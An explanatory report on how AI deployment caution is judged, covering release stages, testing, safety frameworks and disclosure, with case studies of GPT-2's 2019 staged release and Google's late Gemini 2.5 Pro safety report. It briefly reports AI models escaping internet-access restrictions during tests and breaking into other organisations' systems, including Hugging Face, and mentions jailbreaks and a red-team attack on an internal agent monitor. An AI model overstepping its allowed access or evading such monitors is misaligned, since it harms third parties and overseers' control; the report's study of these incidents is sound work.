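# Cautious AI deployment: the organisations known for it and how they are judged

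## What a cautious deployment is and what it is judged on

Deploying an AI system means putting it into use, whether the users are the public, a few selected customers or the developer's own staff. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, commonly say that they do this responsibly, and a few organisations have a reputation for taking more care than the rest. Most people cannot judge such claims directly, because they cannot inspect the model and would not know what to look for if they could. What could they check instead?

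An outsider can look up what an organisation tested, what it disclosed and what it held back. If it held something back, there is also the question of what it gave up by doing so, and whether ordinary commercial reasons would have led to the same decision.

### From training to open weights

A model can pass through six stages on its way into the world, though companies skip some and reorder others.

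| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers, in closed test environments | Nearly everything: it can stop the run, retrain the model or delete it |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | It can withdraw the model, but not the actions the model has already taken |
| Outside testing | Selected evaluators | It can end their access |
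| Restricted access | Vetted organisations, usually for stated purposes | It can close accounts and tighten safeguards |
| General release | Anyone with an account | It can add safeguards or withdraw the model, to the annoyance of customers who rely on it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced | Very little: the copies are out of its reach |

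Companies and researchers define the stages or levels of release slightly differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts releases by access alone into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes "downloadable" releases, in which the developer usually publishes the weights but withholds other parts, from "fully open" ones, which also include the source code and training data. In a staged release, a developer moves along such a scale in steps, with time to observe between them. The practice goes back to OpenAI's handling of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019.

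The step to open weights matters most for reversibility. While a model runs on the developer's computers and people use it through a controlled interface, the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the term for this arrangement, "structured access", to the researcher Toby Shevlane. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can run the model unobserved and alter it, including the parts that make it refuse requests.

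However, withdrawing a model only stops further use, and harm can occur before then. In July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on their internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, treat the episode as evidence that outside testing has wrongly concentrated on models about to go on sale and hardly examined how developers use and contain models internally.

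Internal use is also the stage outsiders see least. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system externally, and that internal use escapes the public scrutiny that often pushes companies to fix a faulty product. The most advanced systems often go to staff first, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that far less is known about how companies decide to do this than about how they decide to release a system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, what protections apply and who is in charge.

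### Testing

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give real help with something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon, so a high score is a bad result. In red teaming, people or other AI models play the adversary and try to make the system misbehave. For example, they might look for a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares red teaming with penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's computers at the client's request. It concludes that testers should hunt for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together, because a checklist finds only the problems its author had in mind.

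A low score on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence than it looks. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may have allowed the model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than real users will have. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the result. The evidence is stronger if the developer reports how hard the testers tried, and stronger still if they tested a version of the model without its usual refusals, since a successful jailbreak gives an attacker roughly the same thing.

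Third-party evaluation, meaning tests by people outside the company, should help with this, but how much depends on the evaluators' access and independence. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), external evaluators typically get limited model access, technical information and time, and each of these limits raises the chance that a test will miss a real danger. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and typically examined a model once, although companies frequently update their systems afterwards. Earlier studies of AI audits, which Ziosi and colleagues review, found that in many "external" assessments the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and sometimes could veto publication of a bad result.

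A more demanding form, the embedded assessment, has since appeared. It gives independent evaluators something like an employee's access to a company's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues describe the first, which took place in March 2026. One person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. These findings are good evidence that the testing was real, though it covered only a small part of one company. The second assessment, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, lasted six days, and the evaluators could not question the model involved.

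### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A test result does not oblige anyone to act on it. Companies link results to action through a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance by the company, at which stronger protections are required.

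In an invented example, a company's framework counts a model as "high risk" for hacking once it can break into three of ten practice networks without human help. Before any customer uses such a model, the company must add a classifier, a second program that reads requests and blocks the dangerous ones, and a red team must fail to get past it in 200 hours of trying. The company's new model breaks into four networks, which crosses the threshold, so the company adds a classifier. The red team gets past the first version on its second day, the engineers rebuild it, and the launch is delayed by five weeks. The classifier doesn't reduce the model's ability to hack, but it makes that ability much harder for customers to use.

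The company chose nearly every number in that story. If the testers had allowed one attempt per network instead of fifty, the model might have succeeded on only two networks, and the company would not have had to act. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a safety margin to cover this kind of uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. They also find that companies mean different things by a threshold. For some, reaching it means they must not release the model or must stop developing it. For others, like the invented company, each threshold requires a particular set of protections, and the release can go ahead once they are in place.

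*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a METR survey of twelve published policies that shows this variety. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. The paper argues that outsiders often cannot compare or audit the thresholds, so a company can justify almost any pace of release and still claim commitments similar to its rivals'. Loose wording gives companies more room. In passages that Charnock and colleagues collected, Anthropic promises outside testing "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary, but outsiders could at least see a breach of a precise threshold, which makes it more useful to them than a sweeping one.

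### Disclosure

The framework sets out what a company intends to do. The system card, which some companies call a model card, reports a particular model's test results, risks and safeguards. Readers can compare what the company promised with what it reported.

Outsiders can, in principle, check what a company discloses about its safety tests. But Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, leave out details of method, or do not name the evaluators, so nobody can ask them about their work. A card is much stronger evidence if it names its evaluators, describes the tests in enough detail for another expert to criticise them, and includes unfavourable results. Replication by outsiders would be stronger still, but companies rarely promise it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted that Anthropic's policy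 at the time committed the company to publishing summaries of its evaluations but did not require a third party to repeat them. Some disclosures cannot be checked at all. OpenAI has published figures on how fast its models are improving, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

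Incident reports, in which a company describes what went wrong, are perhaps the most telling disclosures, because companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet. Who found the problem also matters. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found its three by reviewing 141,000 of its test runs. Google disclosed three break-ins by its Gemini model after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, about four months after they happened. Of the two companies' disclosures, only Anthropic's is evidence that the company looks for its own failures.

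Full openness is not the ideal either. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and that most readers could not interpret them. So that the public does not have to rely on companies "grading their own homework", they propose that an auditor see the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with company finances.

### Restraint, and what it costs

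Restraint can mean delaying a release, limiting access or refusing to release at all. People associate this criterion with caution most readily, but it is easy to misread. A company that says only that it will "take the time needed" has made no commitment that outsiders could later hold it to. A decision to hold back with a date, a reason and a condition for lifting it is better evidence, especially if the company announced it beforehand.

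Two delays by Anthropic show the difference between explaining a delay afterwards and announcing it in advance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. That may well be true, but the account comes from the company that benefits from it. In November 2026 he announced that the company was moving a training run from November to January, and that it might wait longer if the safety work had not produced results by then, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Outsiders can at least see what happens in January, though they will depend on Anthropic to tell them whether the safety work succeeded.

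The first check on any restraint is what the organisation gave up for it, because a sacrifice is harder to fake than a statement. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company could otherwise have used that computing power for research or sold it to customers. OpenAI also says that pausing the training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, as InfoCom reports, which is plausible but difficult to measure from outside.

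The second check is whether the company would have done the same with no concern for safety. A launch can slip because the product has bugs or because chips are short. Keeping a model's weights private prevents some misuse, but it also stops rivals from copying the model, so it proves very little about caution on its own. Solaiman observed in 2023 that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed, and described a tension between reducing risk and concentrating power. Political pressure can also produce careful behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal systems at about the time California sued it over safety failures, and that it linked the agreements to an accord it had signed at the White House. The access is useful whatever the motive, but it is weaker evidence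 of what OpenAI would do without political pressure.

The check often gives no clear result. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company announced the delay eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. A newly listed company could disappoint its shareholders by delaying, which makes the delay look like a sacrifice. But it also has a great deal of cash and good reason to appear trustworthy, which makes the sacrifice look smaller.

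### Reputation and safety

A company's reputation for caution is relative to its competitors. In American aviation, the regulator decides how often a catastrophic accident may acceptably occur, and a manufacturer either meets that standard or fails it. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, so observers compare them with one another, and outside groups have begun to publish grades. The most careful company in a reckless field could still release dangerous systems. Anthropic, which has built much of its name on safety, appears on KTVU's list of break-ins alongside OpenAI, Google and Meta.

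A claim about safety itself would need something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but AI developers have only started to. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. It is an open question whether the method suits a technology that changes this fast. Engineers developed it for mature systems whose failure modes they largely understood. Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on a safety case may create a false sense of safety, because it cannot rule out risks nobody has identified.

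## GPT-2: OpenAI's staged release of 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs in roughly the style of its opening. The company had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. AI researchers at the time usually published their trained models so that others could use and check them. OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about 8% as many as the full model. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

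In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It also reported that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

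OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. The company promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, but did not say under what conditions it would release the full model.

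### Four releases in nine months

| Date | Largest version available | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
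| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Synced (2019) reported the final step on the day it happened. (OpenAI's early announcements give slightly lower counts for the three smaller models: 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In February 2019, OpenAI said only that it was not releasing the trained model. The phrase "staged release" came later, and MIT Technology Review describes the staged plan as a revision the company made in May. The reasoning was sensible enough. Larger models tend to write more coherently, so OpenAI could use what it learned from a smaller version to decide about releasing the next one, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

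### What OpenAI and its partners studied

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with it. The University of Oregon worked on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. The standard agreement required partners to report to OpenAI every four weeks and to show it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, but it would have decided what counted as one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

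Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell first tested articles that a person had selected from the model's output. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Someone producing thousands of fake articles couldn't select each one by hand, so the second study removed that step. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories that continued the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

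The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. OpenAI cited this small gap as a reason to release the full model. That argument is limited because it compares the full model with one OpenAI had already released. It shows that the last step added little risk, at least for stories on this one subject, but not whether the earlier steps were safe. A company that compared each model only with the previous one could eventually release a model it would have considered too risky to release at the start.

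The Middlebury researchers produced the least reassuring result. They fine-tuned GPT-2, or trained it further on a small body of text, using white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, and anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. They then generated about 50 passages from each version, starting from the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The passages mostly matched the ideology of their sources and used its vocabulary. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could retrain the model this way. OpenAI reported the finding but still released the full model.

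OpenAI's first, simple detector identified text from the smallest GPT-2 model with 88% accuracy and text from the full model with 74%, where guessing would achieve 50%. By November a better detector reached about 95%. OpenAI thought this was too low to rely on, and had written in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was wrong about 5% of each kind would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by real people, so more than five in six flagged posts would be human-written. Fine-tuning made detection harder. When OpenAI's researchers retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one method fell to 76%.

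To look for actual misuse, OpenAI's staff watched public forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but nobody who seemed able to carry one out. This is decent evidence about amateurs but hardly any about states or well-funded criminal groups, which don't plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

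### The objections, and how they held up

Many academics disliked the decision from the start. One day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether to release the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

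Outsiders could not test OpenAI's motives, but EFF's narrower complaint was fair. In February, the public evidence of danger consisted mainly of samples that OpenAI's staff had chosen by hand, and the studies of readers and extremist text came months later. The publicity may even have done some harm, because OpenAI's researchers believed that the people discussing misuse on forums had become interested through the media attention.

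A second objection, raised by VentureBeat, was that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the record results OpenAI claimed on several standard tests. The November release only partly fixed this, since OpenAI published the code and weights but not the full dataset. By then, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built a substitute dataset called OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month.

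A third objection was that withholding the model was futile because others could build it themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The best evidence came later that month, when the same two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, published their own full-size version, although neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the false assumption that the model was hard to copy.

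They also argued that defenders needed large text generators to detect generated text. OpenAI's later work weakened this argument, because its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text. Their point about copying still holds, because from late August until November anyone could download a model close to the one OpenAI was withholding. By then the delay served more as a demonstration than as protection, and the company said it was completing the schedule to give others an example of a full staged release.

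Defenders of the decision had two main replies. The first was that the field needed a habit of thinking about misuse before publishing, and GPT-2 was a good occasion to start. An essay in The Gradient argued at the time that this was the only sustainable path for AI research. The second was that waiting does little harm, because a developer can end a delay at any time but cannot undo a release.

Delaying the full model did fairly little harm. People were already using the smaller versions for code completion, grammar correction and games, and OpenAI released the full model after nine months. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so it gave up little revenue, and its main loss was goodwill among other researchers. For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence of what the company would sacrifice for safety when it had a product to sell.

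OpenAI hoped to set a norm, with mixed results. Grover's developers also held back their largest versions at first, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But a norm of waiting protects very little if even one capable group ignores it, and Gokaslan and Cohen had their own reasons to publish. Developers later moved towards keeping models closed, rather than releasing them in stages as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Solaiman found in 2023 that restricted access to language models had become more common since GPT-2.

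### From withholding files to controlling access

When OpenAI introduced its next model, GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights on its own computers instead of releasing them, and let approved users send requests through a programming interface (API). This allowed OpenAI to set rules for particular uses. It generally accepted keyword extraction, prohibited spam, and judged proposals to write social media posts case by case. OpenAI returned to open weights only years later, with gpt-oss.

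Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, developed the general idea that a developer can let people use a model without giving them the underlying file, which they could copy. To do this safely, the developer needs to control who may use the model and for what, and to stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those limits.

By this definition, GPT-2's release was not structured access. Shevlane calls it "selective disclosure", because OpenAI chose which files to publish and had no control over them afterwards. He also considers model size a very crude safety measure, because a smaller GPT-2 is worse at everything, including writing fake news. The same problem affects any attempt to publish only the harmless part of a model. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published it without the last piece of code needed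 to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a replacement for the missing code online, and then they could use it however they liked.

With an API, the developer decides who can use the technology and may have a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane acknowledges this drawback and notes that commercial motives partly explained the GPT-3 arrangement. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as its supporters assume, because people who download a model can use it freely but gain no say in how others use it. His argument seems right, but it supports structured access with outside oversight, and OpenAI was making its own decisions about GPT-3.

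Solaiman's gradient runs from closed to open, with staged release, hosting on the developer's website, access through an API and downloadable models in between. GPT-2 is her main example of staged release. She says the time between stages is useful only if the developer can keep the model from leaking. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

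### Why GPT-2 was a weak test

The 2019 evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's caution prevented some harm or there was little harm to prevent, though the second looks more likely. A full-size copy was available from August, and a determined spammer could have used it without OpenAI's permission, yet in November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its researchers also found that the model needed a good deal of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages, which made it hard to use for the purposes OpenAI feared.

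Looking back on the decision in 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later moved to Anthropic, observed that people can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

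OpenAI also never had to act on a clearly dangerous test result. It had set no threshold in advance, so it was not obliged to act on the Middlebury finding, and it is unknown what finding would have stopped the November release. A model that could do serious damage would be a much harder test of a developer's caution, as Claude Mythos Preview was in 2026, when Anthropic offered it only to defenders.

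## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late safety report and the rules on disclosure since

In 2025 Google let people use Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published any account of the model's risks, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 but published a good deal about it. Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models, had published such accounts before, and it does fairly well when outside groups grade AI developers.

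The model became available on 25 March 2025. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested it before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. Google published one on 16 April, 22 days after release.

### What the first card left out

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was seven pages long. Much of it compared the model with its competitors on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. These comparisons help customers choose a product but are of little use for judging danger.

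The safety scores took up one small table. In Google's automated tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the company's content rules less often than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 3.6 percentage points in text and 4.2 points when the prompt included an image. Google gave no rate for either model, so a fall of 3.6 points could mean a fall from 4% to 0.4%, or from 40% to 36.4%.

Google revised these numbers in a May version of the card. For the same two models, the improvement on text rose from 3.6 points to 7.0, and the improvement on images fell from 4.2 to 0.8. Google said that it had improved its tests and that readers should not compare the results with those in earlier cards. Improving the tests was sensible, but readers of the April card had learned very little from the first numbers.

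The larger omission concerned dangerous capabilities. Google said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results and promised a separate report "coming soon". Google also did not mention testers from outside the company. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

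Google had added the missing results to its updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) by 9 May, 45 days after the release. Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold well below each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift 1, which concerns help with serious cyberattacks. On one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google wrote that models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, and that it would test more often and speed up its work on protections.

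The alert threshold is meant to give Google time before a model reaches the critical level. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident, by the same reasoning, that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Gemini 2.5 did not reach one, but it did set off an alert, which the April card did not mention.

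The disclosure still had gaps in May. Google said that outside testers had also examined whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it reported only its own results in that part of the card.

### The promises and Google's defence

Critics accused Google of breaking several voluntary promises. At the White House in 2023, companies agreed to publish a report, including safety tests, for each significant new public release. A G7 code of conduct from the same year also called for public reporting.

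The promise that caused Google the most trouble was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them and to define which risks would be intolerable. They also agreed to be open about how they did this and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in the assessment.

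In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, published the letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), which was addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Its supporters came from well beyond the group's usual circle and included the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne and the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti. They wanted Google to set a timeline for publishing future safety reports.

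A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google told the magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. Testing after a release can still find problems, but it can't affect the decision to release.

Google's other defence was that the March version was experimental. As Gülen (2025) explained in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, the company published full technical reports only for models it considered past that stage. This defence has some merit, because experimental versions change quickly. Google released a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro in early May, so a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date. However, the danger depends on what a model can do and who can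 use it rather than on how finished the product is, and the experimental version was the one that set off the cyber alert.

It's hard to say whether Google broke the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that it plainly did, but the commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models. They required each company to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025, and Google met that deadline. Google also says it tested the model before release, though outsiders cannot check this claim. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, since Google had agreed to explain their role and said nothing about it in the April card.

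There was also no outside body to judge whether the signatories kept their commitments. When a member of parliament asked the British government for its assessment, the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

### How long other reports took

Other companies also published safety reports late. OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research earlier in 2025 and published the system card weeks afterwards, as Fortune noted. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took almost twice as long as Google to publish a report on its model Grok 4.

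| Model | Developer | Available from | Date of safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None |
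| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September 2026 (selected users), 13 October 2026 (everyone) | 13 October 2026 | 13 days from first access, none from general release |

The dates for Gemini 3 Pro's and Argon's cards come from *Model cards*, a list on Google DeepMind's website. It shows when each card was last updated, so the first version could be older. The number of days also doesn't reflect what a document contains. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap is counted until its dangerous-capability results were published, it could be as long as 45 days.

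### Google's practice with Gemini 4

Google has published much more since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026, Google published a 14-page card and a separate 217-page report.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse, resistance to jailbreaks and loss of control, and describes independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google's main finding was that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching Cyber Uplift 1, the level for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the alert 17 months earlier. It also could not rule this out for a level concerning biological weapons or one concerning a model's ability to evade human oversight. Because Google had published the earlier alert, outsiders could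 see that it had been a good warning.

The report contains far more evidence than the 2025 card, but Google still chooses much of how that evidence is presented. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the report often gave scores without enough explanation to show what they meant. He also noticed that Google sometimes compared Argon with one older Gemini model and sometimes with another, apparently choosing whichever made Argon look better. Google wrote in the Argon card that the results of red teaming "satisfied required launch thresholds", which doesn't help a reader who has never seen the thresholds.

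Google also restricted Argon initially, from 30 September, to trusted security teams in its Fairwind Program because the model was good at finding flaws in software, The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reported. Google said it would use the teams' feedback to improve the safeguards and then release Argon more widely "as soon as possible". It was also taking part in a voluntary US government scheme for access to models before release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 13 October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety the same day.

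The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was released in the same way. Google introduced it on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and gave it first to a subset of cyber defenders, according to Help Net Security (2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*). Google opened it to everyone on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Both restricted periods lasted exactly 13 days. That looks more like a planned schedule than a wait for a particular safety result, though two cases are too few to prove it. The delay is a real precaution, because it gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model, but it costs Google little in lost sales.

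Google announced two more models in November: Hydrogen, a fast model for everyday tasks (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026), and Neon, on the 18th (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

Argon had a card on the day of its general release, but the evidence for Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon is inconclusive. A version of Google DeepMind's list whose newest entry dates from 5 November has no card for any of the three. That version may be older than Carbon's general release, so it doesn't show that any of the cards were late. It does suggest that Google had not yet listed a card for Carbon at least eight days after the first defenders were due to get access. Argon's card, too, has the date of the general release rather than that of the first restricted access.

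Google did give some safety figures when it announced these models. It said that alerts about serious misbehaviour during coding work had fallen by almost 80% from Argon to Carbon, according to Help Net Security. But like the April 2025 scores, this is a change reported without a starting level. For Neon, Google claimed a 99.2% pass rate on an internal honesty test, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Readers would need to know what questions were on the test before taking any reassurance from that result.

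Delays also matter more when models are replaced this quickly. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, and it replaced Argon 36 days after Argon's general release. If Google had published Argon's card 22 days late, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the card would have been missing for more than half of those 36 days.

### What the law now requires

A company that publishes a safety report on launch day may now be doing only what the law requires. The main rules apply to developers of the most capable models, and some duties apply only to the largest companies.

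| Rule | Date | What developers must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; the legal duties behind it began in August 2025 | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office, including how the developer uses the model internally; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A public safety framework; a public report on each new model no later than its deployment; quarterly summaries to the state of the risks from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
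| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A public safety framework that covers internal use; confidential quarterly summaries of internal risks; safety incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. The European code is technically voluntary, but it helps companies follow the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. A company that refuses to sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

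California's rule is the most relevant to the Gemini 2.5 Pro episode. If it had applied in March 2025, Google would probably have had to publish a report by release day, however it labelled the model. Launch-day cards from 2026 are therefore weak evidence of voluntary openness. Gemini 3 Pro's card is somewhat better evidence because Google published it six weeks before SB 53 took effect, although California had already passed the law.

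It is harder to tell whether a restricted release counts as deployment. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A security team with early access may be both testing the model and using it for its own work, so it isn't obvious whether the developer must publish its report when the team gets access or at the general release.

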